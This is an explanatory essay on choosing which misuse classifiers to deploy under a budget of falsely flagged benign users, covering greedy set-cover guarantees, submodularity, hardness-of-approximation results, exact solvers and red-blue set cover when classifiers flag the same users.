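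Each step therefore closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of *V* is missing, which is less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, for every *k*. The greedy rule is therefore guaranteed to reach about 63% of *V*, and the guarantee is higher when few classifiers are chosen, at 75% for two, 70% for three and 65% for ten.

If all four classifiers in the example cost the same and the developer could deploy two, the greedy rule would take R and then S and cover all six classes, which is the best possible result. The rule's mistake in the original example therefore comes from the unequal costs.

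The same argument shows how many extra classifiers the last few percent of coverage can require. *Bicriteria Approximation Algorithms for the Submodular Cover Problem* (2023) considers a greedy rule that stops when it reaches a share 1 − *ε* of its target. The rule needs at most roughly ln(1/*ε*) times as many classifiers as the smallest placement that reaches the whole target. That factor is about 1.6 when the rule stops at 80% of the target, 2.3 at 90% and 3.0 at 95%.

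*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a bound on how many classifiers the greedy rule uses if it continues until it reaches the full coverage target. The bound depends on how much coverage was still missing before the rule added the last classifier. The rule uses at most 3.3 times the smallest possible number of classifiers if 10% was missing, and at most 5.6 times if 1% was missing.

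The greedy rule often does much better than 63%, and mathematicians have tried to explain why. *Maximizing a Submodular Function with Bounded Curvature under an Unknown Knapsack Constraint* (Klimm and Knaack, 2022) uses a measure called curvature. If the developer removed one classifier from the full set of candidates, some share of that classifier's coverage would be lost because no other candidate provides it. The curvature *c* is 1 minus the smallest such share. If at least half of what each classifier catches is missed by all the others, *c* is at most 0.5, and the guarantee for equal costs rises from 63% to (1 − *e*^−*c*)/*c*, which is at least about 79%.

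Curvature doesn't improve the guarantee in the example. Two classifiers catch each class, so removing any one of the four loses no coverage, and *c* is 1. Any candidate list with even one fully redundant classifier also has a *c* of 1. A developer who collects many overlapping candidates will therefore usually have only the basic guarantee.

### A budget with unequal costs

When classifiers have different costs, the greedy rule has to take cost into account. Choosing by coverage alone could use the whole budget on one high-cost classifier that catches slightly more than a low-cost one. But choosing by cost per class covered can also fail badly.

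Suppose the budget is 100 flagged users. A narrow classifier flags 1 user and catches one attack class, while a broad classifier flags 100 users and catches 90 other classes. The rule picks the narrow one because it flags 1 user per class, compared with about 1.11 for the broad one. That leaves a budget of 99, which is too small for the broad classifier, so the rule covers one class when it could have covered 90. With larger numbers, the fraction of the best possible coverage that the rule achieves can be made as small as we like. Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021) point out in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* that the rule on its own therefore doesn't guarantee any constant fraction of the best coverage.

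In the four-classifier example, the harm is smaller and depends on the budget:

| Budget (benign users flagged per 10,000) | Greedy placement | Classes covered | Most classes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | P or Q | 3 | 3 |
| 6 to 9 | R | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | R | 4 | 6 |
| 11 to 14 | R with P or Q | 5 | 6 |
| 15 or more | R and S | 6 | 6 |

With a budget of 10, the rule takes R and has 4 left, which is too little for any other classifier.

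In 1999, Khuller, Moss and Naor suggested a simple fix, which is to run the greedy rule, find the best single classifier that fits the budget, and keep whichever result covers more. This solves the problem with the broad classifier, because that classifier covers 90 classes on its own. It doesn't help in the four-classifier example with a budget of 10, where the greedy rule already chooses R, the best single classifier.

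In the worst case, this repair achieves somewhere between 42.7% and 42.95% of the best coverage, a range that took more than twenty years to establish. Wolsey showed in 1982 that a similar method always achieves at least 35%. Khuller and colleagues stated a guarantee of about 39% for this repair, but Kulik and colleagues report that the proof was flawed and that others later supplied a correct one. In *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (2020), Feldman, Nutov and Shoham raised the guarantee to 42.7% and showed that it could not exceed 46.2%. Kulik and colleagues then lowered that limit to 42.95% by constructing a harder example.

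The developer can get back to 63% by running the greedy rule from every starting set of up to three classifiers that fits the budget, then keeping the best result. In each run, the greedy rule spends the rest of the budget. Khuller, Moss and Naor introduced this method for coverage problems, and Sviridenko proved in 2004 that it reaches 63% for every monotone submodular measure. Starting sets help because a few classifiers may account for much of the best placement's coverage, and one of the runs starts with them.

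Kulik and colleagues, and independently Feldman and colleagues, later showed that starting sets of up to two classifiers are enough for the same guarantee. With 20 candidate classifiers, this reduces the number of runs from at most 1,351 to at most 211, and a computer can easily handle either number. In the example, starting sets of one are enough. If the developer starts with P, only Q fits in the remaining budget of 5, and P and Q together cover all six classes.

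These methods assume that the developer knows the budget in advance. A developer might instead deploy classifiers one at a time and decide later how many false flags to accept. Klimm and Knaack study this case. The developer must choose an order, skip any classifier that doesn't fit the budget, and never remove one already deployed. Whatever the budget turns out to be, their method achieves at least about 35% of the best coverage possible within it.

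The best order need not start with the lowest price. In the example, an order that starts with R covers only four of six classes, or 67%, if the budget turns out to be 10. An order that starts with P and then Q does worst at budgets from 6 to 9, where it covers three classes instead of R's four, or 75% of the best.

### Evidence from water networks

Engineers have tested greedy methods on the similar problem of where to put sensors in a city's water pipes to detect contamination. In *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, Krause, Leskovec and colleagues show that several realistic goals, such as detecting contamination faster and protecting more people from it, have diminishing returns. Their placement methods therefore have provable guarantees.

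The team also entered the 2006 Battle of the Water Sensor Networks, a contest in which thirteen teams placed sensors in a model of a large city water network with 12,527 possible locations. It chose its placements using 3.6 million simulated contamination events. Its greedy method scored 24% higher than the runner-up. The competing methods included genetic algorithms, exact solvers applied to parts of the network, and expert judgement.

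An ordinary greedy run to place 20 sensors took about 30 hours, and the team cut this to about one hour with a shortcut called lazy evaluation. Because of diminishing returns, an old estimate of a sensor's gain is never too low. If that estimate is lower than another sensor's current gain, the algorithm doesn't need to recalculate it. Dutta and colleagues note that the shortcut gives the same placement as the ordinary rule if both break ties the same way. A developer who already has a table of which classifiers catch which attack classes doesn't need the shortcut, but it could save work if measuring each gain required a new round of attacks on the combined system.

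The contest result is encouraging, but the contest didn't measure false alarms. Its goals were faster detection, a higher chance of detection, fewer people affected and less contaminated water consumed. Beating twelve other teams also doesn't show how close a placement is to the best one.

A developer can calculate an upper limit on coverage with the inequality used to prove the 63% guarantee. The developer starts with any set of classifiers and calculates how much coverage each remaining classifier would add to it on its own. They then find the largest sum of these gains for any group of remaining classifiers that fits within the full budget, ignoring the budget the starting set already uses. No set of classifiers within the budget can cover more than the starting set's coverage plus that sum.

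In the example with a budget of 10, R covers four classes. S would add two at a cost of 9, and P and Q would add one each at a combined cost of 10. Either option adds two classes, so the upper limit is 4 + 2 = 6. R may therefore be up to two classes short of the best, so it is worth trying other starting sets. Once one of them leads to P and Q, which cover six classes, the developer knows from the same limit that no placement within the budget covers more.

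## Could a better algorithm exist, and does it matter at this scale?

In the worst case, the greedy rule's cost is roughly ln *n* times the minimum, where *n* is the number of attack classes. Computer scientists have proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better factor on every list, unless a very widely held belief about computation is wrong. But a developer with 20 attack classes doesn't need a fast approximation, because an ordinary computer can find the best placement in under a second.

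### What a hardness result rules out

A hardness-of-approximation result is a proof that a fast, good enough approximation algorithm for one problem would give a fast algorithm for another problem that experts believe has none. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The other problem is often satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which is written as P = NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

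These results concern the worst case, so an algorithm may still do well on every list a real service produces. The results also describe what happens as lists grow without limit, and they don't show that any particular list of 20 or 200 classes is hard.

### How the threshold reached ln *n*

In 1994, Lund and Yannakakis proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor better than about 0.36 ln *n* for set cover. Feige raised this limit to (1 − *ε*) ln *n* in 1998, for any *ε* above zero. Both results needed assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. Feige assumed that some problems with quickly checkable solutions take more than *n*^*O*(log log *n*) steps, which is slightly more than polynomial. The best limit known from P ≠ NP alone was about 0.2 ln *n*.

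*The Projection Games Conjecture and the NP-Hardness of ln n-Approximating Set-Cover* (Moshkovitz, 2015) closed most of this gap with a new version of Feige's proof. When Moshkovitz first presented the proof in 2012, it depended on an unproved conjecture. In 2014, Dinur and Steurer proved as much of the conjecture as she needed, so P ≠ NP is now enough to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a ratio of (1 − *ε*) ln *n*. The greedy rule's worst-case ratio is ln *n* − ln ln *n* plus a constant, so there is almost no room to improve on its guarantee. The limit applies even if every set has the same cost.

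The proof starts from a problem called label cover. We start with a network that has points on the left, points on the right and links between them, and we must label every point. Each link has a rule that converts the left point's label into a label for the right point, and we satisfy the link if the right point has that label. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can distinguish networks in which we can satisfy every link from networks in which we can satisfy only a tiny fraction of them.

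Moshkovitz turns such a network into a set cover problem in three steps:

1. Each right point gets its own block of elements to cover.
2. For each label the right point could have, she divides its block into *D* equal pieces, one for each of its *D* links. The divisions for different labels are unrelated to each other, as if she had made them at random.
3. For each left point and each label it could have, she creates one set. For every link from that point, the set contains one piece of the block at the other end. The piece comes from the division for the label that the link's rule produces.

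If some labelling satisfies every link, we can choose one set for each left point. The *D* pieces that these sets contribute to any block then come from the same division, so together they cover the block exactly.

If every labelling fails on nearly all links, most blocks receive pieces from different divisions, and these pieces overlap. Each new piece covers only about 1/*D* of what is still uncovered. A block of *u* elements therefore needs about *D* ln *u* pieces instead of *D*, which makes the whole cover larger by a factor of about ln *u*. Moshkovitz makes the blocks so large that ln *u* is almost ln *n*. An algorithm with a guarantee clearly better than ln *n* could then distinguish the two kinds of network, and so solve SAT.

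For example, with a block of 1,024 elements and *D* = 10, ten matching pieces cover the block, but it takes about 66 mismatched pieces. The ratio is about 6.6, close to ln 1,024, which is about 6.9.

The same picture suggests why the limit for a fixed number of sets is 1 − 1/*e*. Ten mismatched pieces cover 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of the block that ten matching pieces would cover completely. As *D* grows, this share falls towards 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. The greedy rule guarantees that limiting share when costs are equal. Kar, Saha and Sahu (2026) note in *Parameterized Approximation of Max k-Weight CSP* that no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

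### What changed in October 2026

Some theorems also put a lower bound on the running time needed for a better guarantee. Many of them relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is the hypothesis that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three terms, grows exponentially with the number of variables.

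OpenAI refuted ETH on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic published a second refutation the same month. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms for *v* variables as 2 to the power *O*(*v* log log *v* / √log *v*). This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *v*. Between a thousand and a million variables, the factor multiplying *v* falls by less than a tenth, so the algorithms don't help with practical placement problems. They are still far from polynomial time, so P ≠ NP is as plausible as before, and the limits of ln *n* and 63% still stand.

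A known algorithm guarantees a factor of (1 − *γ*) ln *n* in roughly exp(*n*^*γ*) steps, for any *γ* between 0 and 1. With 10,000 classes, halving the guaranteed factor from 9.2 to 4.6 would take about *e*^100, or 10^43, steps if we ignore constants in the exponent. *Tight Bounds on Subexponential Time Approximation of Set Cover and Related Problems* (Cygan, Halldórsson and Kortsarz, 2020) proves that, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm can guarantee this factor in exp(*n*^(*γ* − *δ*)) steps, for any *δ* above zero.

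Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. According to SH, no algorithm can solve SAT on formulas of length *L* in 2^(*L*^(1 − *ε*)) steps, for any fixed *ε* above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this. Brunner and colleagues show that SH is equivalent to a recent proposal called Weak ETH, and that many old lower bounds follow from it with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, gives an example of the loss: for a formula of size *s*, SH rules out an exponent of *s*^0.99 but allows *s*/log *s*. Theorists disagree about whether Weak ETH is a reasonable assumption, according to *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026).

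Brunner and colleagues don't list set cover among their restated bounds, but the result of Cygan and colleagues also holds under SH. Their proof converts a faster set cover algorithm into one that solves SAT in about exp(*s*^(1 − *δ′*)) steps, for some fixed *δ′* above zero. SH rules out such a SAT algorithm, just as ETH does. The bound is no weaker under SH because its exponent already included a small loss, *δ*.

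### Choosing only a few classifiers

A developer might limit the number of classifiers instead of their total cost, perhaps because each one needs staff to maintain it. A computer can check whether some *k* of *m* candidates cover every class by trying all combinations, which takes roughly *m*^*k* steps. There are only 142,506 ways to choose five classifiers out of 30, but about 8 trillion ways to choose five out of 1,000.

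Theorists have asked whether an algorithm's running time could avoid having *k* in the exponent of *m*. They usually assume that W[1] ≠ FPT, which means that no algorithm can avoid this for certain problems, such as finding *k* points in a network that are all linked to each other. The October results didn't refute this assumption. *Almost Optimal FPT Inapproximability for k-SetCover* (Guruswami and Ren, 2026) shows that, if the assumption holds, an algorithm without *k* in the exponent can't guarantee a cover within a factor of log *m*/log log *m* of the smallest. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the proof. *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover* (Lin and Zheng, 2026) independently proves a similar limit. The greedy rule achieves a factor of order log *m* if the number of classes is at most a fixed power of *m*, so it is again close to the best possible.

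Claims about how fast the exponent must grow depended more on unproven assumptions. Lin (2019), in *A Simple Gap-producing Reduction for the Parameterized Set Cover Problem*, derived several of them from different assumptions. *FPT Approximations for Connected Maximum Coverage* (2026) describes the corresponding results for maximum coverage, which relied on ETH or a stronger version, Gap-ETH. In the table, *c* is a positive constant that can differ between rows.

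| Claim | Original assumption | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a cover of *k* classifiers takes at least about *m*^(*ck*) steps | ETH | Follows from the *k*-OV hypothesis instead |
| So does getting within a factor of about log *m*/log log *m* | ETH, for the slightly lower exponent *ck*/log *k* | Lin and Zheng prove a similar bound from *k*-OV |
| Getting within a much smaller factor takes about *m*^(*k*/2) steps | *k*-SUM hypothesis | Stands |
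| Guaranteeing more than 63% of the coverage of the best *k* takes at least about *m*^(*ck*) steps | Gap-ETH, later ETH | Open again |

The *k*-OV hypothesis is almost a statement about set cover. Given *k* lists of strings of zeros and ones, the problem is to pick one string from each list so that no position has a 1 in every chosen string. If each string is a classifier, each position is a class, and a 1 means that the classifier misses the class, such a choice is a full cover. The hypothesis is that no algorithm does much better than trying every combination. The first row of the table is therefore almost the same as the hypothesis, and Lin and Zheng extend it to approximate covers.

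The 63% limit also has an exception when only a few candidates catch each class. For this case, Kar and colleagues describe algorithms that get as close as we like to the best coverage. Their running time grows quickly with *k*, the number of candidates per class and the accuracy required, but only polynomially with the length of the list. Kar and colleagues also prove that, unless W[1] = FPT, no such algorithm exists if a class counts only when at least two deployed classifiers catch it. A developer who requires this backup therefore faces a harder problem.

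### Finding the best placement exactly

If costs add, dynamic programming finds the best placement for a short list of attack classes. The computer keeps a table of the lowest cost found so far for covering exactly each possible group of classes. At the start, the entry for covering nothing is 0 and the other entries are empty. For each classifier in turn, the computer takes every group that already has a cost, adds the classifier's classes and cost, and records the new total if the entry for the enlarged group is empty or the new total is lower.

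In the four-classifier example, there are 2^6 = 64 groups, so the method takes at most 64 × 4 = 256 steps. The computer first fills the entry for all six classes with P and Q, at a cost of 10. It later finds that R and S cover the same classes at a cost of 15, so it keeps 10.

The developer can also use the finished table to solve the budget problem, by picking the group with the most weight among those whose entries are within the budget. The table doesn't need to be recalculated if the budget or the weights change.

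With 20 classes and 30 classifiers, the method takes about 2^20 × 30, or 31 million, steps. Offering five thresholds for each classifier raises this only to 157 million. But each extra class doubles the work. At a billion steps per second, 30 classifiers would require:

| Attack classes | Table entries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 0.03 seconds |
| 30 | 1 billion | 32 seconds |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 9 hours |
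| 50 | 1,000 trillion | 13 months |

Memory becomes a problem before time does. Faster algorithms exist when no classifier catches more than *k* classes. *An algorithm for k-set cover* (Alman, Li and Pratt, 2026) reduces the exponent in the running time by a fraction close to 1/*k* for large *k*. The set cover conjecture is that no algorithm can achieve a fixed base below 2 for every *k*.

A long list of classes doesn't make the problem hard by itself if there are few classifiers. Thirty classifiers with one threshold each allow about 1.07 billion placements, and a computer can check them all even if there are thousands of classes. With five thresholds each, there are about 2 × 10^23 placements, which is far too many to check.

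### Proving that a placement is the best

For longer lists, the developer can give the integer program to a standard solver. The solver avoids checking every placement by using linear programming to calculate a lower bound on the cost of a whole group of placements. It discards the group if that bound is no lower than the cost of a cover it has already found.

The reduced greedy charges in the previous section gave a lower bound of this kind. Other prices for the attack classes work too, as long as none is negative and no classifier costs less than the total price of the classes it catches. In the example, we can set the price of a and d at 3, the price of c and f at 2, and the price of b and e at 0:

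| Classifier | Total price of the classes it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| P (a, b, c) | 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| Q (d, e, f) | 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| R (a, b, d, e) | 3 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 6 | 6 |
| S (c, f) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 9 |

The six prices add up to 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, which again proves that P and Q are optimal. A linear-programming solver finds the prices with the highest sum without running the greedy rule first.

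The highest possible sum of prices can be lower than the minimum cost of a full cover. Suppose three classifiers each flag 10 users. The first catches classes a and b, the second b and c, and the third a and c. Any full cover needs two classifiers and costs 20, but the prices can sum to at most 15, with a price of 5 for each class. A cover would also cost 15 if the developer could deploy half of each classifier.

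The solver closes this gap by branching. If the developer leaves out the first classifier, both of the others are necessary, at a cost of 20. If the developer deploys it, class c still needs one of the others, so the cost is again at least 20. This proves that 20 is the minimum.

In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially, but solvers can often handle hundreds of classes and candidates. Even a solver that doesn't finish is useful. If it stops with a cover that flags 520 users and a lower bound of 500, the developer knows that the cover is at most 4% above the minimum. For that list, this is much more informative than a general guarantee of ln *n*.

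### When the list gets long

Attack classes multiply when a developer defines them by several features at once. For example, 20 kinds of harm, 15 disguises and 50 languages give 15,000 classes. With that many classes, dynamic programming over subsets is impossible, and the approximation factor ln *n* is 9.6.

Much of that list may be redundant. If the same classifiers catch two classes, the developer can merge those classes and add their weights. In the example, a and b merge, as do d and e, which reduces six classes to four. If the languages fall into five groups and the harms into four, and every classifier performs the same within each group, 15,000 classes shrink to 4 × 15 × 5 = 300.

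If every classifier that catches misuse class A also catches class B, a developer who needs full coverage can drop B from the list, because any set of classifiers that catches A also catches B. Dropping B isn't safe when the developer has a fixed budget, because the chosen classifiers may catch B and miss A. In either version, the developer can discard a classifier if another one catches at least the same classes at no greater cost.

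If the shortened list is still too long for an exact solution, the developer can use Lin and Zheng's algorithm, which runs the greedy rule until few classes remain uncovered and then solves the rest exactly. Suppose there are 200 classes and 1,000 candidates with equal costs, and the smallest cover has five classifiers. After at most 11 greedy choices, no more than 20 classes remain uncovered. Dynamic programming covers these with at most five more classifiers, in about a billion steps. The total is at most 16, while Young's bound for the greedy rule alone allows 24.

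Worst-case hardness could therefore matter for a service with hundreds of candidate classifiers and thousands of classes that don't merge. But testing each of 15,000 classes with 100 attacks would take 1.5 million attacks, so the developer would probably run short of test data before computing time.

The dynamic program also works only if costs add. They don't when the same benign user can set off several classifiers, because the cost of the next classifier then depends on which users the placement already flags. Knowing the total cost of a group of classes is no longer enough, and the problem becomes red-blue set cover, which is much harder to approximate.

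## What changes when several classifiers flag the same benign users?

Suppose the six benign users R flags are all among the nine that S flags, and P and Q together flag ten other people. R and S then disturb 9 benign users in 10,000 instead of 15, while P and Q still disturb 10. Every full cover contains one of these two pairs, so R with S is now the best choice.

A developer who adds the classifiers' costs gets both versions of the decision wrong. An exact solver using added costs deploys P and Q, which flags 100 more people than necessary in a service with a million benign users. With a budget of 9, the same solver deploys only R and covers four classes, because R and S appear to cost 15, though the budget actually allows both and would cover all six classes. The greedy rule still ends with R and S, which was a mistake in the earlier example but is correct once the overlap is counted.

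Adding up the benign users each classifier flags never underestimates how many people are flagged, but it can count the same person more than once. A placement whose sum is within the budget is therefore certain to fit, though the developer may overlook a better one whose sum exceeds it.

### Diminishing returns on the cost side

Let *U(A)* be the number of different benign users that placement *A* flags. A user flagged by several classifiers in *A* counts once, just as an attack class counts once in *N(A)*, so the proof that *N* is monotone and submodular also works for *U*. In the example, S flags 9 users on its own but adds only 3 to a placement that contains R.

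The greedy rule works as well as it does because coverage has diminishing returns, but diminishing returns in the number of benign users flagged cause trouble for it. A classifier that flags many benign users on its own may add almost none to the total once the deployed set includes others that flag the same people. A rule that adds one classifier at a time may never build such a set.

An obvious fix is to count only the users each classifier newly flags. In the example, the revised rule picks R, which flags 6 users for four classes, then S, which flags 3 new users for two classes. It stops there with 9 users flagged, which is the minimum.

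The repair can also fail badly. Suppose there are 20 attack classes and the developer has two classifiers for each class, a specialist and a keyword filter. Each specialist flags 9 people whom no other classifier flags, while the keyword filters all flag the same 10 security engineers. Deploying all 20 filters would flag only 10 people. But the rule picks a specialist first, because a specialist adds 9 flagged people and a filter would add 10. The specialists flag none of the engineers, so the first filter would still add 10 people at every later step, and the rule ends with 20 specialists that flag 180 people.

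### Red-blue set cover

Carr and colleagues introduced a version of set cover in 2000 in which each set contains some blue elements and some red ones. The goal is to cover every blue element while covering as few red elements as possible. Here the blue elements are attack classes, the red elements are benign users, and each set is a classifier, so a benign user flagged by several chosen classifiers counts only once.

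Abidha and Ashok (2022), in *Red Blue Set Cover Problem on Axis-Parallel Hyperplanes and Other Objects*, note that ordinary set cover is the special case in which every set has a red element of its own. Adding up the benign users each classifier flags thus amounts to assuming that no two classifiers flag the same user. They also define a version with weighted red elements. A developer could use the weights to count a hospital's account more heavily than a casual user's, or to merge all users flagged by exactly the same candidate classifiers into one element.

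Abidha and Ashok give four rules for shrinking a problem with a limit on red elements:

- If only one classifier catches some class, deploy it. The users it flags then cost nothing more, so remove them from the other classifiers' totals.
- If a classifier catches no remaining class, discard it.
- If a classifier flags no remaining user, deploy it.
- If a classifier alone flags more users than the limit allows, discard it.

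These rules can settle the four-classifier example without a search. Suppose the developer wants to know whether any full cover flags 8 users or fewer. S alone flags 9, so the last rule rules it out. Of the remaining classifiers, only P catches class c and only Q catches class f, so the first rule requires both. Together they flag 10 users, so no full cover flags 8 or fewer, and R and S, which together flag 9, are optimal.

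### From a square root to a cube root

Let *m* be the number of candidate classifiers, *n* the number of attack classes and *b* the number of benign users. Carr and colleagues found an algorithm that keeps the number of benign users flagged within a factor of 2√*m* of the minimum when every classifier catches only one class. Elkin and Peleg (2007) extended this to classifiers that catch any number of classes, with a factor of 2√(*m* log(*b* + *n*)).

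That remained the best guarantee until Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian (2023), in *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment*, reduced the power of *m* from a half to a third. Their algorithm has five main steps:

1. Guess the number of users *T* that the best placement flags. A binary search can find a suitable value.
2. Set aside a limited number of users whom the most candidates flag, and treat them as already flagged. Then sort the candidates into groups, so that those in one group each flag between *g* and 2*g* of the remaining users, where *g* differs between groups.
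3. Pick one group and one benign user, and consider only the candidates in that group that flag this user. The algorithm tries every such combination and keeps the most promising.
4. Use linear programming to choose a fraction of each of these candidates, so that together they catch as many classes as possible while flagging at most *T* users.
5. Treat the fractions as probabilities and choose whole classifiers accordingly. Return to step 3 until the placement covers every class.

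A counting argument justifies step 3. Suppose the members of the best placement that fall in one group cover *c* classes, with each class assigned to one member that catches it. Each member flags at least *g* users, so there are at least *cg* pairs of a class and a user whom its assigned classifier flags. These pairs involve at most *T* different users, so some user appears in at least *cg*/*T* of them. The members that flag this user therefore cover at least *cg*/*T* classes. In the keyword filter example, picking any of the ten engineers would single out the 20 filters.

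The cube root comes from balancing the limits for two kinds of classifier in step 5, which are separated by a cut-off that depends on a number *z*. The classifiers with fractions above the cut-off flag at most *gz* users in total. Those with fractions below it flag at most 4*mg* log *b*/*z*² users on average, because step 2 ensures that few candidates flag the chosen user. The two limits are equal when *z* is the cube root of 4*m* log *b*.

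With 1,000 candidates, the cube root of *m* is 10 and 2√*m* is about 63. However, the full factor is of order *m*^(1/3) log^(4/3) *b* log *n*, and with a million benign users, log^(4/3) *b* alone is about 54. The result shows how the difficulty grows on very long lists, but it gives no useful guarantee for a list of 20 classifiers.

### How much overlap adds to the difficulty

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can come close to the logarithmic guarantee that holds when costs add. Dinur and Safra (2004) proved that, under the same condition, no such algorithm can guarantee a factor of about 2^((log *m*)^(1 − *ε*)), where *ε* shrinks slowly towards zero as *m* grows. This factor grows faster than any power of log *m* but more slowly than any fixed power of *m*. They proved the result for an equivalent problem about logical circuits, and Carr and colleagues observed that it carries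 over to red-blue set cover.

The limit holds even if every classifier catches one attack class and flags two benign users. If the classifiers' costs were simply added together, this case would be trivial, because the developer could take the lowest-cost classifier for each class. The difficulty comes entirely from working out which classifiers share their flagged users. The proof assumes only that P ≠ NP, and Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 brings the question of whether P = NP closer to an answer.

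Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian prove a higher limit, of nearly *m*^(1/4), by assuming an unproved conjecture. They start from minimum *k*-union, the problem of choosing *k* sets that together contain as few different elements as possible. Choosing *k* sets that contain as many as possible is maximum coverage, for which the greedy rule achieves 63%. Chlamtáč, Dinitz and Makarychev (2016), in *Minimizing the Union*, found that the minimising version seems far harder. Their best algorithm guarantees a factor only slightly above *m*^(1/4), and the conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can do much better.

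Finding the *k* sets with the smallest union becomes a red-blue problem if the elements are benign users and each set also catches about ln *k* of *k* invented attack classes, chosen at random. Covering every class then takes at least about *k*/ln *k* sets, and the *k* sets with the smallest union cover them all with a probability of at least 63%. A good algorithm for the red-blue problem would therefore find many sets with a small union.

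According to the dense-versus-random conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect certain dense groups hidden in random networks as the networks grow. For example, suppose a network has a million points, each linked at random to about 1,000 others. In a typical group of 1,000 points, each point has about one link to the rest of the group, but in a hidden group of the same size, each has about 30. The conjecture covers this hidden group because its links per point are a slightly smaller power of the group's size (1,000^0.49) than the network's links per point are of the network's size (1,000,000^0.5). The *m*^(1/4) limit needs the hypergraph version of the conjecture, which allows links that join three or more points. If each link is a set of points, a dense group provides many sets with a small union.

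*Detection of Dense Subhypergraphs by Low-Degree Polynomials* (Dhawan, Mao and Wein, 2023) gives evidence for the conjecture. It proves that a broad family of tests, including counts of small patterns of links, can't detect randomly generated hidden groups below this threshold. Other algorithms might still succeed, and theorists don't have the tools to prove that this sort of problem is hard for every algorithm.

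The AI results of autumn 2026 don't appear to have changed the status of the dense-versus-random conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the October 6 results in theoretical computer science and related fields, lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another assumption behind many hardness results, but no result on dense-versus-random. The later refutation of ETH doesn't contradict the conjecture. So the *m*^(1/4) limit is still conditional, and if it holds, the best possible power of *m* is between a quarter and a third.

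### A reassuring bound for ordinary lists

Developers can often do much better than these worst cases. If no benign user sets off more than *r* classifiers in the best placement, the greedy rule with added costs flags at most *r* × *H(d)* times as many people as the best placement does.

Let *T* again be the number of different people the best placement flags. Adding up its classifiers' separate costs counts each of these people at most *r* times, so its added cost is at most *rT*. By the harmonic bound for added costs, the greedy placement's added cost is at most *H(d)* times the lowest added cost of any full cover, and so at most *H(d)* × *rT*. The greedy placement can't flag more different people than its added cost, so it flags at most *H(d)* × *rT* different people.

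In the four-classifier example, R and S flag the same six people, so *r* is 2. *H(4)* is about 2.08, so the bound is 4.17 times the minimum. If the developer finds the lowest added cost exactly, the bound no longer includes *H(d)* and is 2 times the minimum. The exact solver chooses P and Q, which have a cost only 10/9, or about 1.11, times the minimum.

The bound is close to tight. In the example with keyword filters, each engineer sets off all 20 filters in the best placement, and each classifier catches one class. So *r* is 20, *H(1)* is 1, and the rule may flag up to 20 times as many people as the best placement; it actually flags 18 times as many. If the specialists flagged 99 users each and the filters all flagged the same 100, the ratio would be 19.8.

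Wan and colleagues proved a more precise guarantee, which replaces *r* with the best placement's added cost divided by its true cost. For R and S, that is 15/9, or about 1.67. This ratio is the average number of classifiers a flagged person sets off, so a few people who set off many classifiers weaken the guarantee only slightly.

A developer doesn't know the best placement in advance and therefore can't calculate either number directly. Iyer and Bilmes (2013), in *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints*, use curvature instead, this time for the cost. The cost curvature *κ* is 1 minus the smallest share of any candidate's flagged users whom no other candidate flags. If the best placement has *K* classifiers, the ratio of its added cost to its true cost is at most *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)(1 − *κ*)). For a best placement of five classifiers:

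| Smallest share of users unique to one candidate | Cost curvature *κ* | Factor by which overlap weakens the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 3.57 |
| 0% | 1 | 5 |

R has no flagged users of its own, so *κ* is 1 in the four-classifier example.

Iyer and Bilmes also show that curvature matters much more in the cost than in the coverage, where high curvature changes the guarantees only by a constant factor. When the cost has a curvature of 1, no polynomial-time algorithm that can only look up the total costs of placements can guarantee a factor much better than √*m*. The cube-root algorithm guarantees a better factor because it uses the list of people each classifier flags. Records of individual flags are therefore more useful than totals, even totals for combinations of classifiers.

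Iyer and Bilmes suggest improving a selection of classifiers by repeatedly updating their costs. The developer first finds a selection by adding up the classifiers' separate costs, then recalculates each cost to reflect overlaps with that selection and solves the problem again. This method can get stuck. Suppose the first selection is P and Q, which flag none of the same users as R or S. The costs of R and S then stay at 6 and 9, so the method never accounts for the overlap between them.

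For the budget problem, the guarantee is relative to what a smaller budget could achieve. Suppose the budget is 100 people and *r* is 2. If a placement flags at most 50 different people, its classifiers' separate counts of flagged people add up to at most 100, so it fits the budget. The budget problem's method with starting sets then reaches at least 63% of that placement's coverage.

### When adding is nearly right

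If classifiers made false flags independently of one another, overlap would hardly matter at low rates. If ten classifiers each falsely flagged 0.05% of users, adding their rates would give 5,000 people in a million, and about 4,989 different people would be flagged. At 5% each, the rates would add up to 50% of users, but about 40% would be flagged.

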